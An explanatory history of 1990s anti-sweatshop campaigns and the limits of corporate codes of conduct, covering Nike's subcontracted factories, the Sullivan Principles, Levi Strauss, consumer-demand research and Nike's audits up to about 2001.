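# Anti-sweatshop campaigns and the limits of corporate codes of conduct

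## Subcontracted clothing production and the first corporate codes

Anti-sweatshop campaigns are efforts by unions, students, churches and other activists to improve conditions in the factories that make clothes and shoes for well-known companies. A sweatshop is a workplace with some mix of very low pay, excessive hours, danger, abuse and breaches of labour law, though the word has no single legal definition. The modern wave of campaigning dates from 1991, and Nike became its best-known target. Nike and its competitors responded by writing labour standards for their suppliers' factories and sending inspectors to them. The record of the results now covers more than thirty years, and it is of some interest outside the clothing trade because AI developers have been writing safety policies for themselves since 2023.

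Most of the companies did not own the factories in question. A brand designs, markets and sells the goods, while a supplier, an independent factory or contractor, makes them to the brand's order.

### Nike's business model

Nike relied on outside manufacturers almost from the start. In 1964, Phil Knight and Bill Bowerman put in $500 each to import running shoes from Japan. According to company legend, Knight was a business student at Stanford when he noticed that the leading shoe companies still manufactured in expensive countries such as the United States and Germany, and thought he could undersell them with Japanese shoes. Locke, Qin and Brause (2006) retell this story in *Does Monitoring Improve Labor Standards?*, a study for which Nike shared its own audit data.

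Japanese production became more expensive for American buyers during the 1970s as the labour market tightened, the oil crisis hit and the exchange rate moved against them. Nike ran its own factories in Maine and New Hampshire but closed them in the early 1980s, and by 1982 some 86% of its athletic shoes came from Korea and Taiwan. When costs rose there too, Nike urged its existing suppliers to open plants in Indonesia, China and Vietnam, guaranteed them large orders, and placed its own employees in the new plants to oversee quality and production.

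Around 2005, more than 800 factories in 51 countries made Nike goods and together employed over 600,000 workers. Nike itself had 24,291 employees, about one for every 25 factory workers, and most of them were in the United States.

### Who answered for the workers

Those 600,000 people worked for the suppliers. A brand buys finished goods under a commercial contract, and the firm that runs the factory ordinarily bears the legal duties of an employer, such as paying wages and keeping the building safe. LeBaron, Lister and Dauvergne (2017), in *Governing Global Supply Chain Sustainability through the Ethical Audit Regime*, treat this as the arrangement's central innovation, because companies could hand over the risk, the liability and the duties of employment along with the sewing. This may not have been Nike's motive, since the history that Locke and colleagues give is mostly about costs,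 but the effect was the same. Nike's managers at first reasoned that because the workers were not legally their employees, they were not their moral responsibility either. That position was awkward because Nike had its own staff on the factory floor.

Most host governments had labour laws but enforced them weakly. In *Monitoring Multinationals* (2003), Gay Seidman, a sociologist at the University of Wisconsin, explains that developing countries depended on multinational companies for capital, technology and access to foreign markets. Governments that believe their growth depends on attracting new investors tend to be lenient with existing ones. Some went further and set up free trade zones where national labour law did not apply. Their fear of losing investors seems reasonable given that Nike, a major buyer, had already left Japan and was leaving Korea.

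LeBaron and colleagues argue that governments chose to cut back labour inspection, in rich countries as well as poor ones. They reject the explanation that poor countries lacked the means to inspect. They cite an American estimate that an employer would have to stay in business for 1,000 years to face even a 1% chance of a visit from federal labour inspectors.

### Standard, inspection, consequence

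Private regulation partly filled the gap. Under it, companies or other non-state bodies set, monitor and enforce standards in place of governments. In the clothing trade, this involves three steps: a standard, an inspection and a commercial consequence.

A code of conduct is a company's written set of labour standards, which its suppliers must accept. In 1996 the U.S. Department of Labor surveyed the largest American clothing manufacturers and retailers for Congress, and 36 of the 42 whose answers it could publish had a policy against child labour in the goods they imported. Some had issued a public statement of principles, while others had only sent suppliers a letter or added a clause to the purchase order. Codes that went beyond child labour typically covered some combination of forced labour, discrimination, health and safety, wages, hours, and freedom of association, which is workers'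 right to form and join unions and to bargain collectively. Wage provisions usually required only the local legal minimum or the going rate in the local industry. A factory in a country with a very low minimum wage could therefore comply fully and still pay very little.

In a social audit, the brand's own staff or a hired firm visits the factory and compares what it finds with the code. Monitoring bodies that companies did not run alone came later. In 1996, the U.S. Department of Labor found that few companies had any formal system for monitoring their codes and that very few of them interviewed workers. Some relied entirely on what the department called contractual monitoring, in which the supplier signed a statement that it complied. Only three companies unconditionally required suppliers to post the code where workers could read it.

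Even a diligent auditor has much less power than a government inspector. LeBaron and colleagues point out that state inspectors can impose fines, start prosecutions and recover unpaid wages, whereas a private auditor cannot even make a factory owner unlock a drawer or protect a worker who talks. Inspectors' findings are often public, while an auditor's go to the client. LeBaron and colleagues also acknowledge that state inspectorates have problems, including corruption.

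Enforcement of the codes therefore depends on commercial pressure. Locke and colleagues describe how audits supply information that consumer groups use to press the brand, and that the brand uses to press the supplier, which stands to lose orders. The aim is remediation, the correction of violations found by the audit. A credible threat to cancel orders does more good than cancelling them, which corrects nothing by itself and can leave workers worse off. In Bangladesh, according to the Department of Labor, bad publicity, boycott threats and cancelled orders led factories in the mid-1990s to dismiss thousands of children, with no provision for what happened to them next.

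A brand's influence over a supplier depends on how much of the supplier's business it provides, and for how long. This differed between Nike's footwear and apparel suppliers. Only 70 of its about 830 suppliers made shoes. Shoe factories are large and expensive to build, and Nike had dealt for years with a handful of Korean and Taiwanese firms that developed prototypes from its designs and then passed the specifications to their plants across Southeast Asia. Apparel came from 576 factories. Garment workshops are small, labour-intensive and cheap to set up, and until January 2005 import quotas kept the industry from consolidating as footwear had. Fashions changed quickly, so contracts were short and orders sometimes small, and most of these factories also sewed for Nike's competitors. Locke and colleagues conclude that Nike had less influence over apparel factories and less chance to inspect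 them regularly.

Other companies had even more suppliers to monitor. Elliott and Freeman (2004), in *White Hats or Don Quixotes?*, counted over 2,000 suppliers in more than eighty countries for the department store JC Penney, and over 50,000 contractors and subcontractors for Nordstrom. Inspecting 50,000 contractors is much harder than mailing each of them a code.

### The Sullivan Principles

The three steps had already been tried in South Africa, where from 1977 to 1994 American companies with operations there could sign the Sullivan Principles, a voluntary code with outside monitoring and published grades. Advocates of later codes often cited it as a success, and Seidman examined how it had worked.

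General Motors invited Leon Sullivan, a Baptist minister from Philadelphia, onto its board when activists demanded black directors. At his first meeting, in May 1971, an Episcopal bishop proposed that the company leave South Africa. Sullivan spoke in favour, and the resolution won 1.29% of the shares voted. Over the next five years he came to think that American firms might do more good by staying and treating their black employees better. He drafted a code with corporate executives and published it in March 1977. It called on companies to desegregate canteens, washrooms and work stations, give equal pay for equal work, train black employees and improve their lives outside the workplace. The code left out trade unions, apparently because several key companies refused to include them. It also stayed within apartheid law, including the rules that reserved skilled jobs for whites.

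Companies signed Sullivan's code under pressure from their shareholders. After police fired on student demonstrators in Soweto in June 1976, American students began demanding that universities sell their shares in firms with South African links. Harvard and then other universities compromised by keeping shares only in companies that could show they were promoting reform. They judged companies by Sullivan's code because it was the only standard available. Pension funds, cities and state legislatures adopted it too. The code had 78 signatories in 1977 and 112 in 1985, out of some 250 American corporations in South Africa.

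Middle managers from the signatory companies designed the first reporting forms and planned to publish only a composite report. But investors wanted to know about particular companies, so Arthur D. Little, a firm in Cambridge, Massachusetts, began publishing a grade for each. Grade I meant "making acceptable progress," III meant the company had not reported, and IV was for recent signatories. The companies paid about $18,000 a month for this.

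Seidman found that Arthur D. Little, which monitored compliance, did no research of its own and relied on questionnaires filled in by local managers. Company auditors confirmed some items, such as payroll figures, but nobody checked the numbers of trainees or black employees. The firm consulted no one in South Africa who worked in or with the companies. When researchers asked black union activists in the mid-1980s about the Sullivan Principles, the most common answer was "The what?" Sullivan later extended the principles to cover freedom of association, but the monitors never asked employees about unions and, as far as Seidman could establish, never monitored that principle. Many companies with consistently top grades never recognised a union representing black workers.

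Spending on community projects was the only item based entirely on verified data. Within about five years, managers had learned that paying for classrooms and ambulances was the surest way to get a good grade, whether or not it helped, and other aims such as desegregation and promotion faded. Signatories spent more than $15 million on community projects and related programmes between 1977 and mid-1985. The share of supervisors who were black, coloured or Asian rose from 3% to 16% over the life of the code, but Seidman found no evidence that signatories had narrowed the gap between black and white average pay.

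The rating gave companies a strong commercial incentive. Head offices feared a bad grade, perhaps more than they needed to, since studies at the time found little effect on share prices, and many tied local managers' bonuses to the rating. One American businessman in South Africa said that "all needed the highest rating for business reasons." But the rating was a poor measurement, so much of the resulting effort was misdirected. Seidman grants that the system changed how some managers thought about their obligations. She also warns against generalising from the pressure behind it, because apartheid was a plain and monstrous wrong that kept thousands of people organised for decades, and forced overtime in a distant factory rarely has that effect.

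Sullivan gave up on the code for a different reason. In 1985, following Desmond Tutu's lead, he announced that he would call for companies to leave unless South Africa abolished apartheid within 24 months. The government refused him a visa. In 1987 he withdrew his support for the code and told the companies to leave, arguing that their presence could now only be seen as support for the regime. Better questionnaires would not have met this objection, because even a company that fully complied with every principle would still have been paying taxes to the apartheid state.

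### Levi Strauss and Saipan

Levi Strauss & Co., the San Francisco jeans maker, was the first clothing company to write a code for its suppliers. Unlike most large apparel firms, it still ran factories of its own, but by 1991 it also had almost 700 outside contractors, mostly in Asia and Latin America. *Levi Strauss & Co. Global Sourcing Guidelines* (Adams 1994), a Stanford business school case, reports that some executives feared these contractors' practices would damage the brand and its reputation for high ethical standards.

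Elliott and Freeman say that Levi's adopted its code of conduct after allegations of abuse among its suppliers on Saipan, an island in the Northern Marianas. Saipan is American territory, where the US Labor Department enforces wage law, so weak foreign governments cannot explain what happened there. Some years later the Los Angeles Times was still reporting violations on the island. *Garment Maker in Saipan to Pay Nearly $1 Million in Back Wages* said that one factory owed that sum to hundreds of Chinese immigrant workers, and that the department had found violations there twice within a year.

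Michael Kobori, a Levi's vice-president, gave Reuters Events a gentler account of the code's origin in *The jeans icon Levi Strauss is also a pioneer of supply chain*. He said that sourcing managers had been uneasy about factory conditions since the 1980s and proposed some rules, and that competitors laughed. Both accounts may be true, but unease that went back to the 1980s does not explain why the code came when it did. What happened in Saipan might explain the timing.

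The date of Levi's code is uncertain. The company gives 1991 in both its *Global Sourcing and Operating Guidelines* and its *2025 Supplier Code of Conduct Implementation Guidebook* (2025). The Labor Department's 1996 report gives the same year for the first apparel code, but the footnote, reproduced in Apparel Search's *The Apparel Industry and Codes of Conduct*, attributes the claim to Levi's. However, Baron and Wu (1994), in *Levi Strauss & Co. in China*, describe the company as still formulating its guidelines in early 1992. The work probably began in 1991 and continued into 1992. Elliott and Freeman also call it the first code on sweatshop issues, so Levi's claim to have been first does not depend on the exact date.

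The guidelines had two parts. One set out how to judge countries on conditions too large for any single contractor to control. The other, the Terms of Engagement, set requirements for the contractors. *Levi Strauss & Co. Terms of Engagement Audits* (Baron, 1994) recounts that, to apply these requirements, Levi's wrote a standard audit form, trained its own personnel and set out to inspect every contractor's facilities. *Levi Strauss stops contract with Danastri* (Harsono, 1994) reported that in April 1994 the company stopped placing orders with a Jakarta garment factory that it believed had ignored its guidelines on worker rights.

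Levi's had this complete model a few years before most of the industry had gone beyond the first step. The company controlled every part of it and could also reverse its own decisions. It pulled production out of China with some publicity, then announced in April 1998 that it would go back. *Levi Strauss Returns Production to China* (Democracy Now!, 1998) covered the dismayed reaction of human rights groups.

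Workers on Saipan sued the factories and the American companies that bought from them. The settlement, reported by the Los Angeles Times (2002), put three retired judges in charge of monitoring, with power to order back pay and place persistent offenders on probation. All 23 manufacturers still operating on the island signed, as did retailers including Target and Abercrombie & Fitch. Of the remaining defendants, only Levi's refused. It had stopped doing business on the island soon after the suit began, and its spokeswoman said that the allegations were untrue and that settling would compromise the company's values.

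## How the 1990s campaigns put pressure on clothing brands

Levi's had a code by about 1992, but most of its competitors acted only after bad publicity. In an early case, Wal-Mart published a code called Standards for Vendor Partners in 1993, after a television broadcast showed children in a Bangladeshi factory sewing clothes with Wal-Mart labels.

According to Elliott and Freeman, companies accused of using sweatshops usually said they had known nothing, then announced a code, then resisted letting outsiders check whether they were following it, because the outsiders might find problems that cost money to fix. Campaigners then tried to hold the company to its own promises. One round of publicity was therefore seldom enough, and Wal-Mart was in the news again within three years.

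### Gap, Kathie Lee Gifford and Phillips-Van Heusen

The National Labor Committee, a group started in 1981 to oppose the Reagan administration's policies in Central America, was behind several of the best-known cases. Charles Kernaghan, its director from 1990, was a former psychology professor who used props effectively. MR Online's *Two URPE Insights* describes a video in which he holds up a newspaper advertisement offering American firms a Salvadoran seamstress called Rosa Martinez for 57 cents an hour, then the same advertisement from a year later, offering her for 33 cents.

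The committee's campaign against Gap also concerned El Salvador, where management at the Mandarin factory, a Gap contractor, refused to let workers form a union and fired the organisers. Under pressure from the committee and a religious group, the People of Faith Network, Gap agreed in December 1995 to let a local non-governmental organisation monitor the factory. Gap also worked to improve conditions and guaranteed the factory a minimum number of orders, which made up for business lost to the bad publicity. When Elliott and Freeman wrote, the monitoring continued, but the employees still had no union.

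The Kathie Lee Gifford case followed in spring 1996. Gifford hosted a morning talk show and lent her name to a line of clothes sold at Wal-Mart. The labels promised a share of the profits to children's causes. Bullert (2000), in *Strategic Public Relations, Sweatshops, and the Making of a Global Movement*, credits a publicist, Ellen Braune, with helping Kernaghan see why a celebrity made a good target. The campaign centred on Wendy Diaz, a fifteen-year-old Honduran orphan who had worked long hours at one of the plants since she was thirteen to support herself and three younger brothers.

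Gifford denied the allegations, then wept on air and said she hadn't known. She condemned the practices and promised her clothes would never again come from such a place. It then emerged that a New York sweatshop had also made some of them, and the Labor Secretary, Robert Reich, recruited her for his campaign against American sweatshops. In August 1996 the Clinton administration launched the Apparel Industry Partnership to negotiate a common code for the industry. Gifford joined it, but Wal-Mart did not. Elliott and Freeman rated the main campaigns on a scale up to 5 and gave the campaign over Gifford's clothes a 1, because they could detect no change in Wal-Mart's behavior.

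Kernaghan next targeted Disney, whose licensees made clothes in Haiti, but without success. Shoppers ignored the protests he staged outside a Disney store in New York. One subcontractor pulled out of Haiti, and its plant shut down. Elliott and Freeman suggest that the campaign failed because parents find it hard to refuse a child who wants the latest Disney product, and because the chief executive, Michael Eisner, was not visibly associated with good causes and so could not easily be made to look like a hypocrite.

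Bruce Klatsky, the chief executive of the clothing company Phillips-Van Heusen, sat on the board of Human Rights Watch. His company asked the group to investigate complaints at a Guatemalan plant in which the company had a stake. After the report, in March 1997, the plant recognised a union, the first in Guatemala's clothing export sector. In December 1998 the company closed the plant, saying that it had lost a major contract and had too much capacity, while production continued at non-union plants elsewhere in the country. Critics asked why it couldn't have cut back at one of those instead. The company's motive remains unclear, but Elliott and Freeman argue that a multinational can undo a successful union just by moving its orders.

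### The market for standards

Elliott and Freeman explain these mixed results as the product of a "market for standards." Shoppers care how workers are treated but can't see this in the store, so they don't act on their demand for decent conditions until a campaign informs them. The outcome then depends on how much they will punish a bad factory or reward a good one.

Two economists commissioned a survey of a small random sample of Americans in autumn 1999. Some respondents imagined a $10 T-shirt made under poor conditions. Nearly two thirds would not buy it at any price, and the remaining third wanted an average discount of $4.30. For a shirt with an assurance of good conditions, people would pay an average of only $1.83 extra. That average includes people who would pay nothing extra. Among the 78% who would pay more, the average works out at about $2.35, still well short of $4.30.

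Demand for goods made under good conditions was also very sensitive to price. A 1% price increase would reduce sales by 3.7% to 4.9%, depending on the item and the question. For the shirt made under bad conditions, a 1% price cut would increase sales by only about 0.3%, even among people still willing to consider it, so discounting would do little to recover sales lost in a scandal.

In another survey that year, by the University of Maryland, 76% of respondents said they would pay $25 for a $20 garment certified as not made in a sweatshop. This seems more encouraging for a company that wants to sell clothes made in good conditions, but raising the price could still reduce its revenue. A shop that sells one $20 garment to each of 100 customers takes in $2,000. If it raises the price to $25 and 24 of them leave, it takes in $1,900.

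Elliott and Freeman's demand curve therefore has a kink. The price a firm can charge falls steeply if its standard drops below S\*, the standard that shoppers will accept, but rises only a little if its standard goes above S\*. The firm chooses the standard at which price exceeds cost by the most, and the outcome depends on which of three cost curves it faces.

Suppose, for example, that each step up towards S\* raises the price of a shirt by 50 cents, and each step beyond it by 10 cents.

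- If each step costs 60 cents, no improvement pays for itself and the firm ignores the campaign. Workers may end up worse off, because the firm now earns less on each shirt and is likely to order fewer.
- If each step costs 30 cents, the firm improves conditions as far as S\* and stops there, since the next step would cost 30 cents and bring in 10.
- If each step costs 5 cents, the firm goes further than the campaign demanded. Elliott and Freeman's example is the switch by Nike and Reebok to water-based glues, which a company could advertise and which might also reduce injuries and improve morale.

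Disney's case was different again, because the campaign never moved shoppers in the first place and the price stayed where it was.

The kink also depends on the issue. In the Maryland survey, 81% of Americans wanted to keep out imports made by children who were forced to work or had no chance of schooling, 77% wanted to keep out goods from unsafe workplaces, and only 42% wanted to keep out goods from places where workers could not unionise. This fits what happened in Central America, where Gap accepted monitors but its contractor's workers got no union, and the Guatemalan union lasted less than two years.

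Companies and campaigners fought so hard over information partly because news of a bad factory hurts a brand far more than news of a good one helps it. A brand therefore has little to gain from publishing its suppliers' addresses.

### Labels in real shops

All these figures measure stated intentions, and people can tell an interviewer that they would turn down a sweatshop T-shirt without ever having to do it. Elliott and Freeman acknowledged that nobody had yet systematically tested the idea by selling labelled goods next to similar unlabelled ones. Researchers have since run several such experiments.

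*Is There Consumer Demand for Fair Labor Standards?*, by Hiscox and Smyth, describes an experiment at ABC Carpet and Home, an expensive Manhattan store, between June and October 2005. The store sold two comparable brands of candles and two of towels, and put a "Fair and Square" sign on one brand of each, saying that its makers worked under fair conditions. It sold the labelled brands first at the normal price, then at 10% more, then at 20% more. The sign alone raised sales by roughly 10%, though the estimate was imprecise. With the higher prices, sales of the labelled candles rose by 16% and then 26%, and those of the labelled towels by 34% and 32%.

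Surprisingly, sales grew faster when prices went up. Shoppers may have found the label more believable on a more expensive product, or taken the higher price as a sign of quality. Hiscox and Smyth could not tell which, because the store did not let them raise prices on the unlabelled brands. Total sales of candles and towels hardly changed, so the gains seem to have come largely from the brand on the neighbouring shelf, whose makers had given the store the same assurances about working conditions. Shoppers were responding to the label, which is a little discouraging for anyone who hopes they will reward better factory conditions.

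ABC's customers were also richer than most, and perhaps more interested in social causes. Hainmueller and Hiscox (*The Socially Conscious Consumer?*, 2015) ran a larger and better-controlled test among bargain hunters at 111 Banana Republic outlet stores. For four weeks in 2010, randomly chosen stores displayed a sign about fair and safe working conditions, a sign about fashion, or no sign. The fair-conditions sign raised sales of a $130 women's suit by 14%, though this narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06). It had no detectable effect on sales of $18 yoga pants or $12 men's T-shirts.

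The $12 T-shirt is the closest match in these experiments to the shirt in Elliott and Freeman's survey, and the label had no measurable effect on its sales even when the price stayed the same. The label was weak, though, because it was the company's own unverified claim and stood on the display table instead of hanging from the garment.

In a third experiment, described in *Consumer Demand for Fair Trade*, Hainmueller, Hiscox and Sequeira found that an established certificate, the Fair Trade label, raised sales of an American grocery chain's two most popular coffees by almost 10%. Buyers of the more expensive coffee accepted an 8% price increase, but a 9% increase cut sales of the cheaper one by 30%. The cheaper coffee therefore lost about 3.3% of its sales for each 1% increase in price, close to the 1999 survey's prediction for goods made under good conditions.

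These experiments support the flat part of the curve, where some customers pay a modest premium for good conditions. None tested the steep part, and a shop would be unlikely to agree to display a sign about a firetrap factory. Retailers' behaviour offers a hint about it, though. Hiscox and Smyth had first approached many stores in Boston and Harvard Square, and The Harvard Crimson's *Fair Trade Draws Buyers, Study Says* reported that many of them feared drawing any attention to labour issues. The stores apparently thought even a favourable label might make customers wonder about their other products.

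### Confronters, engagers and boycotts

If shoppers punish companies for bad working conditions more than they reward them for good ones, a campaign has to keep publicizing bad news. But someone also has to negotiate with the companies, and the same people can rarely do both. Morton Winston called the two kinds of activist confronters and engagers, a classification that Elliott and Freeman adopt. Confronters, such as the National Labor Committee, believe that companies respond only to a threat to their profits. Engagers try to persuade companies to do the right thing.

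Elliott and Freeman argue that confronters and engagers need each other. Companies could easily ignore the engagers' polite requests if nobody was picketing their shops, and they could dismiss the confronters' demands as impossible if nobody was offering terms they could accept. Confronters find it hard to compromise, and engagers lose credibility when they do. Winston warned that if confronters keep attacking companies that have begun to reform, other companies may decide it is safer not to start.

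Most groups, including the confronters, avoided calling for boycotts because a fall in sales would hurt the workers they were trying to help. They relied instead on the threat of lost sales, much as the codes relied on the threat of cancelled orders. Even without a boycott, bad publicity could put jobs at risk, as it did when the plant in Haiti closed and Mandarin lost orders.

Campaigners were just as reluctant to recommend brands. Each label had thousands of suppliers, so someone would probably find an abuse at one of them eventually, embarrassing any group that had endorsed the brand. Shoppers therefore heard far more about which companies were at fault than about where to shop instead. Elliott and Freeman quote an exasperated schoolgirl in Ontario: "Just tell me what kind of shoes are okay to buy, okay?"

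### What the targeted companies lost

In a study of American boycotts between 1990 and 2005, King (2011) distinguishes two kinds of damage a movement can do to a company. Market disruption makes it harder for the company to earn or raise money, while mediated disruption harms its image through the press. The anti-sweatshop campaigns clearly caused mediated disruption. Tim Bartley and Curtis Child looked for both kinds in data on American firms from 1993 to 2000.

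Economic Sociology & Political Economy's *How does "naming and shaming" by Social Movements influence corporations?* (2014) summarises research which found that anti-sweatshop campaigns reduced sales only for certain types of firm, and also affected stock prices. The campaigns changed specialist ratings of corporate responsibility too. They did modest harm to general business reputations, but the companies most admired in the business world mostly stayed near the top. Ohio State University's *Study finds why some firms are named and shamed by activists* adds that the firms that lost sales were specialised clothing and footwear brands, and that major campaign events hurt share prices "at least for a while."

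Slides from Stanford University (2021), which list Bartley and Child's paper among their sources, report that sales fell 4.7% and stock returns were 1.5% below what investors would otherwise have expected. A company would certainly notice losses of that size, but the fall in sales is far smaller than the share of people in the survey, nearly two thirds, who refused the T-shirt at any price. Some of the gap must come from shoppers who never heard about a campaign, and some probably comes from shoppers who heard about one and bought the clothes anyway.

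In later work on 151 clothing companies, summarised by The Society Pages, Bartley and Child found that activists tended to target firms that advertised, had a good public image and already ran social responsibility programmes. Once activists had targeted a company, they were more likely to target it again. Heavy reliance on foreign factories did not necessarily make a company a target. Choosing companies with reputations to lose made tactical sense, but it left producers of unbranded clothes largely alone, and Elliott and Freeman thought conditions in those producers' factories might well be worse.

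## Nike from denial to publishing its factory list, 1991–2005

The campaign against Nike began in Indonesia, with one researcher and some money from the American government.

### Fourteen cents an hour

Jeff Ballinger, a lawyer and former textile union organiser, spent nearly four years in Indonesia. In 1989, with a grant from the US Agency for International Development, he surveyed export factories around Jakarta to see whether they paid the minimum wage. More than half did not, and he reported that some of the worst offenders made shoes for Nike. *Cicih Sukaesih's North America Nike Tour* (Fanshawe, Dufresne, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) quotes his recollection that Nike complained bitterly to the agency's staff in Jakarta. The staff then gave him about $600,000 for a much bigger survey.

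The American press began criticising Nike's Asian factories in 1991. Ballinger's best-known evidence was one monthly pay slip from an Indonesian shoe worker called Sadisah, discussed in *The new free-trade heel*, an article for Harper's Magazine (Ballinger, 1992). She earned just under 14 cents an hour, or $1.03 for a basic day of seven and a half hours. She also worked 63 hours of overtime, for which she got an extra 2 cents an hour. Her net pay for the month was about half the price of one pair of the shoes she made.

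Ballinger put the labour cost of an $80 pair at about 12 cents. An Indonesian labour official, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *New Shots Fired in Indonesia Wage War* (1992), put it at about $1. Both figures are a very small part of the price, and they may differ because they count different workers. The newspaper's reporter visited a line of 30 workers who made 350 pairs a day. Their basic pay of 91 cents a day each comes to about 8 cents a pair, and their take-home pay with overtime to about 20 cents. So 12 cents is plausible for the workers on one line, while $1 might include everyone else in the factory.

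John Woodman, who ran Nike's operations in Indonesia, answered that the workers were better off with their jobs than without them. He said Nike was helping the country by "indirectly employing 30,000 people." Because Nike employed them only indirectly, its role was to tell the six factories, when they signed a contract, that it expected them to obey Indonesian labour law.

A study sponsored by an American union institute found that the six factories paid workers on "probation" less than the minimum wage, sometimes for a year, and imposed illegal amounts of compulsory overtime. Even the full minimum wage near Jakarta covered only 67% of a worker's basic physical needs, by the Indonesian government's own estimate. The newspaper found that conditions in Nike and Reebok factories were generally better than at other shoe and garment makers. That doesn't contradict Ballinger, because a factory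 can underpay its workers and still be cleaner and safer than its neighbours.

Nike adopted a code of conduct in 1992, and in 1994 it hired the accounting firm Ernst & Young to audit compliance. This was a change of position, because setting labour standards for factory workers implied that Nike had some responsibility for them. The change was slow. In AlterNet's *Sweaty Sneakers* (2000), Trim Bissell of the Campaign for Labor Rights said activists had struggled for years to make Nike admit it had any control over conditions in the factories.

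Factories could also display a code without it doing much for workers. Willamette Week's *Nike's Achilles' Heel* describes a Thai seamstress named Lern, who began sewing for Nike and other brands in 1998 and had to wear Nike's code on a string around her neck. She typically worked 15 hours a day, and her boss fined workers $11 for yawning. However, she earned between $7 and $16 a day, above the Thai minimum of $3.70.

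### Cicih Sukaesih's tour

Ballinger's research attracted little attention at first. Bullert counts only 21 articles in the American press between 1989 and 1995 that linked Nike to strikes in Indonesia. Then Medea Benjamin of Global Exchange, a human rights group in San Francisco, heard him on the radio and offered to help him bring a fired Nike worker to the United States.

Cicih Sukaesih helped organise a walkout by 600 workers at an Indonesian shoe factory. They earned about a dollar a day and wanted the legal minimum of $1.30. The factory fired her and 23 others. In July 1996 she toured five American cities in two weeks. Global Exchange paid no more than $1,500 for the airfare, and its publicist interested Bob Herbert, a New York Times columnist, in her story before she arrived.

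She visited shoe shops and tried on a pair of Nikes for the first time, after four years of making them. They cost two or three months' wages. Nike was spending heavily on its image at the time, but security staff threw her out of the Niketown store in Portland. Phil Knight refused to see her at Nike's headquarters, and a guard took the glasses away when she and Benjamin began pouring themselves water.

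Sukaesih asked Nike to rehire the fired workers and make its contractors pay decent wages. Like most of the campaign groups, she did not want a boycott. She returned in 1997 for a second tour, which also included Canada and focused on recruiting unions to the campaign.

### Footballs, a friendly report and a leaked audit

In June 1996, a month before the first tour, Life magazine published photographs of children in Pakistan stitching footballs, including a small boy with a Nike ball. Woodman's argument that people were better off with the job was much harder to make about a child.

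Five years later, Nike said it had begun ordering footballs from Sialkot in 1995 and had realised by that autumn that village contractors were doing the stitching, sometimes with children. It said it then moved all these orders to one company, Saga Sports, which agreed to build supervised stitching centres and hire nobody under 18. If this account is right, Nike knew about the child labour well before Life reported it.

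Investors also pressed Nike. At the company's annual meeting in September 1996, the United Methodist Church's pension fund proposed an independent review of its overseas factories. Shareholders voted the proposal down, but Knight promised to invite an independent group within a year and publish its findings, as Baum (1996) reported in *Nike Says Group Will Have Chance To Review Asian Factories*.

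Andrew Young, a civil rights leader and former American ambassador to the United Nations, carried out the best-known review that followed. Nike hired his consulting firm in early 1997. He visited twelve factories in China, Indonesia and Vietnam, spending a few hours at each and using interpreters supplied by Nike. In June he concluded that Nike was doing a good job but could do better, and he recommended some outside monitoring. He did not examine wages, which had been the main complaint since Ballinger's first survey. Nike bought full-page newspaper advertisements to publicise the report.

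In March 1997, Thuyen Nguyen, a New York businessman, reported physical abuse, unsafe conditions and forced overtime at Nike's contractors in Vietnam. Nike had no specific punishment for breaking its code of conduct, so Nguyen recommended fining contractors and dismissing any factory manager after three violations. *The Nike Controversy*, a student paper by Wilsey and Lichtig, reprints his recommendations.

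In November 1997 someone leaked an Ernst & Young audit of Tae Kwang Vina, a large shoe plant near Ho Chi Minh City. The auditors had found illegal overtime, and toxic fumes in parts of the plant at up to 177 times the Vietnamese legal limit. *FACTs and FAQs about Nike's labor abuses*, a campaigners' fact sheet, cites the audit as its source for a 65-hour work week. Nike replied that the factory had since cut overtime and improved ventilation. But Ernst & Young had written the audit in January, so Nike already had it when it advertised Andrew Young's conclusion in June.

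Dara O'Rourke, an environmental researcher who had been inside the plant, published the audit with a critique arguing that it was much too lenient. The auditors had relied heavily on information from management, had little expertise in chemical hazards and had missed abuses that he knew of. They had not interviewed workers confidentially away from the factory. Locke and colleagues use the case to illustrate how an auditor's incentives can bias its findings when companies pay for the audit.

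The criticism is fair, though Ernst & Young did report some very damaging facts. The more obvious defect was that it reported them only to Nike. Without the leak, neither the public nor the workers breathing the fumes would have seen the figures.

### Phil Knight's six promises

Knight made his main concessions in a speech at the National Press Club in Washington on 12 May 1998. By then protesters were picketing Niketown store openings, and the filmmaker Michael Moore had released *The Big One*, in which he confronted Knight about young workers in Indonesia. Literary Hub's *The Student Movements That Went Toe-to-Toe With Nike* notes that Knight planned to open three more Niketowns that year. Nike had just reported a 69% fall in quarterly earnings. Knight denied that the controversy had done material financial damage, and CNNfn's *Nike CEO* (1998) attributed the fall to trouble in Asian markets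 and an oversupply of shoes in America.

When Knight said in the speech that Nike products "have become synonymous with slave wages, forced overtime, and arbitrary abuse," he was listing what people said about the company, though the line is often quoted as a confession. He also said in the speech that child labour had never been a problem for Nike, and he told reporters that Nike had no abusive conditions in its factories "and really never have."

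He also defended the use of Ernst & Young. Accountants exist to be independent, he argued, and if they weren't, "The whole New York Stock Exchange is built on a fraud." But regulators and angry shareholders can pursue an auditor who signs off false accounts, and nobody had comparable powers over an auditor who missed forced overtime in Vietnam.

Even so, he made six specific promises. Three years later, Connor (2001) checked whether Nike had kept them in *Still Waiting For Nike To Do It*, a report for Global Exchange. The group had organised Sukaesih's tour and was hardly neutral, but Connor assessed each promise separately and gave Nike some credit.

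| Promise in 1998 | What Connor found in 2001 |
|---|---|
| Air in all shoe factories to meet American workplace standards | Nike claimed success, but it warned factories before testing and did not regularly publish results |
| Minimum age of 18 in shoe factories and 16 in clothing factories | Evidence of workers under 16 kept emerging |
| Non-governmental organisations to join the monitoring, with published summaries | One non-profit had audited one factory |
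| Free secondary-school courses for all shoe workers | The programme had grown, but most workers could not afford to give up overtime to attend |
| Small business loans for 4,000 families in four countries | The loans went to people outside Nike's factories |
| Money for university research and public forums | Nike funded some research but refused reputable academics access to factories |

Nike came closest to keeping the promise about air. Connor accepted that it had made important progress in removing toxic chemicals, though independent experts still found dangerous exposures on the few occasions when they got into the factories. According to CSRwire's *Nike Issues FY04 Corporate Responsibility Report*, Nike later said that average solvent use per pair of shoes had fallen by about 95%, from 340 grams in 1995 to 16. The figure is Nike's own and measures solvent use rather than what workers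 inhale, but a cut that large must have improved the air.

Nike adopted the age limits, exempting existing workers, but found them harder to enforce. In 2000, workers at a Cambodian contractor told the BBC on camera that they were under 15. Nike checked the records of all 3,800 employees and interviewed those whose ages were in doubt, but admitted that it still could not be sure, because anyone could buy proof of age for about $5.

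Rights groups cared most about Nike's promise to use outside monitors, which it had not kept by 2001. Nike was relying instead on the Fair Labor Association, a monitoring body in which the companies themselves had a large say.

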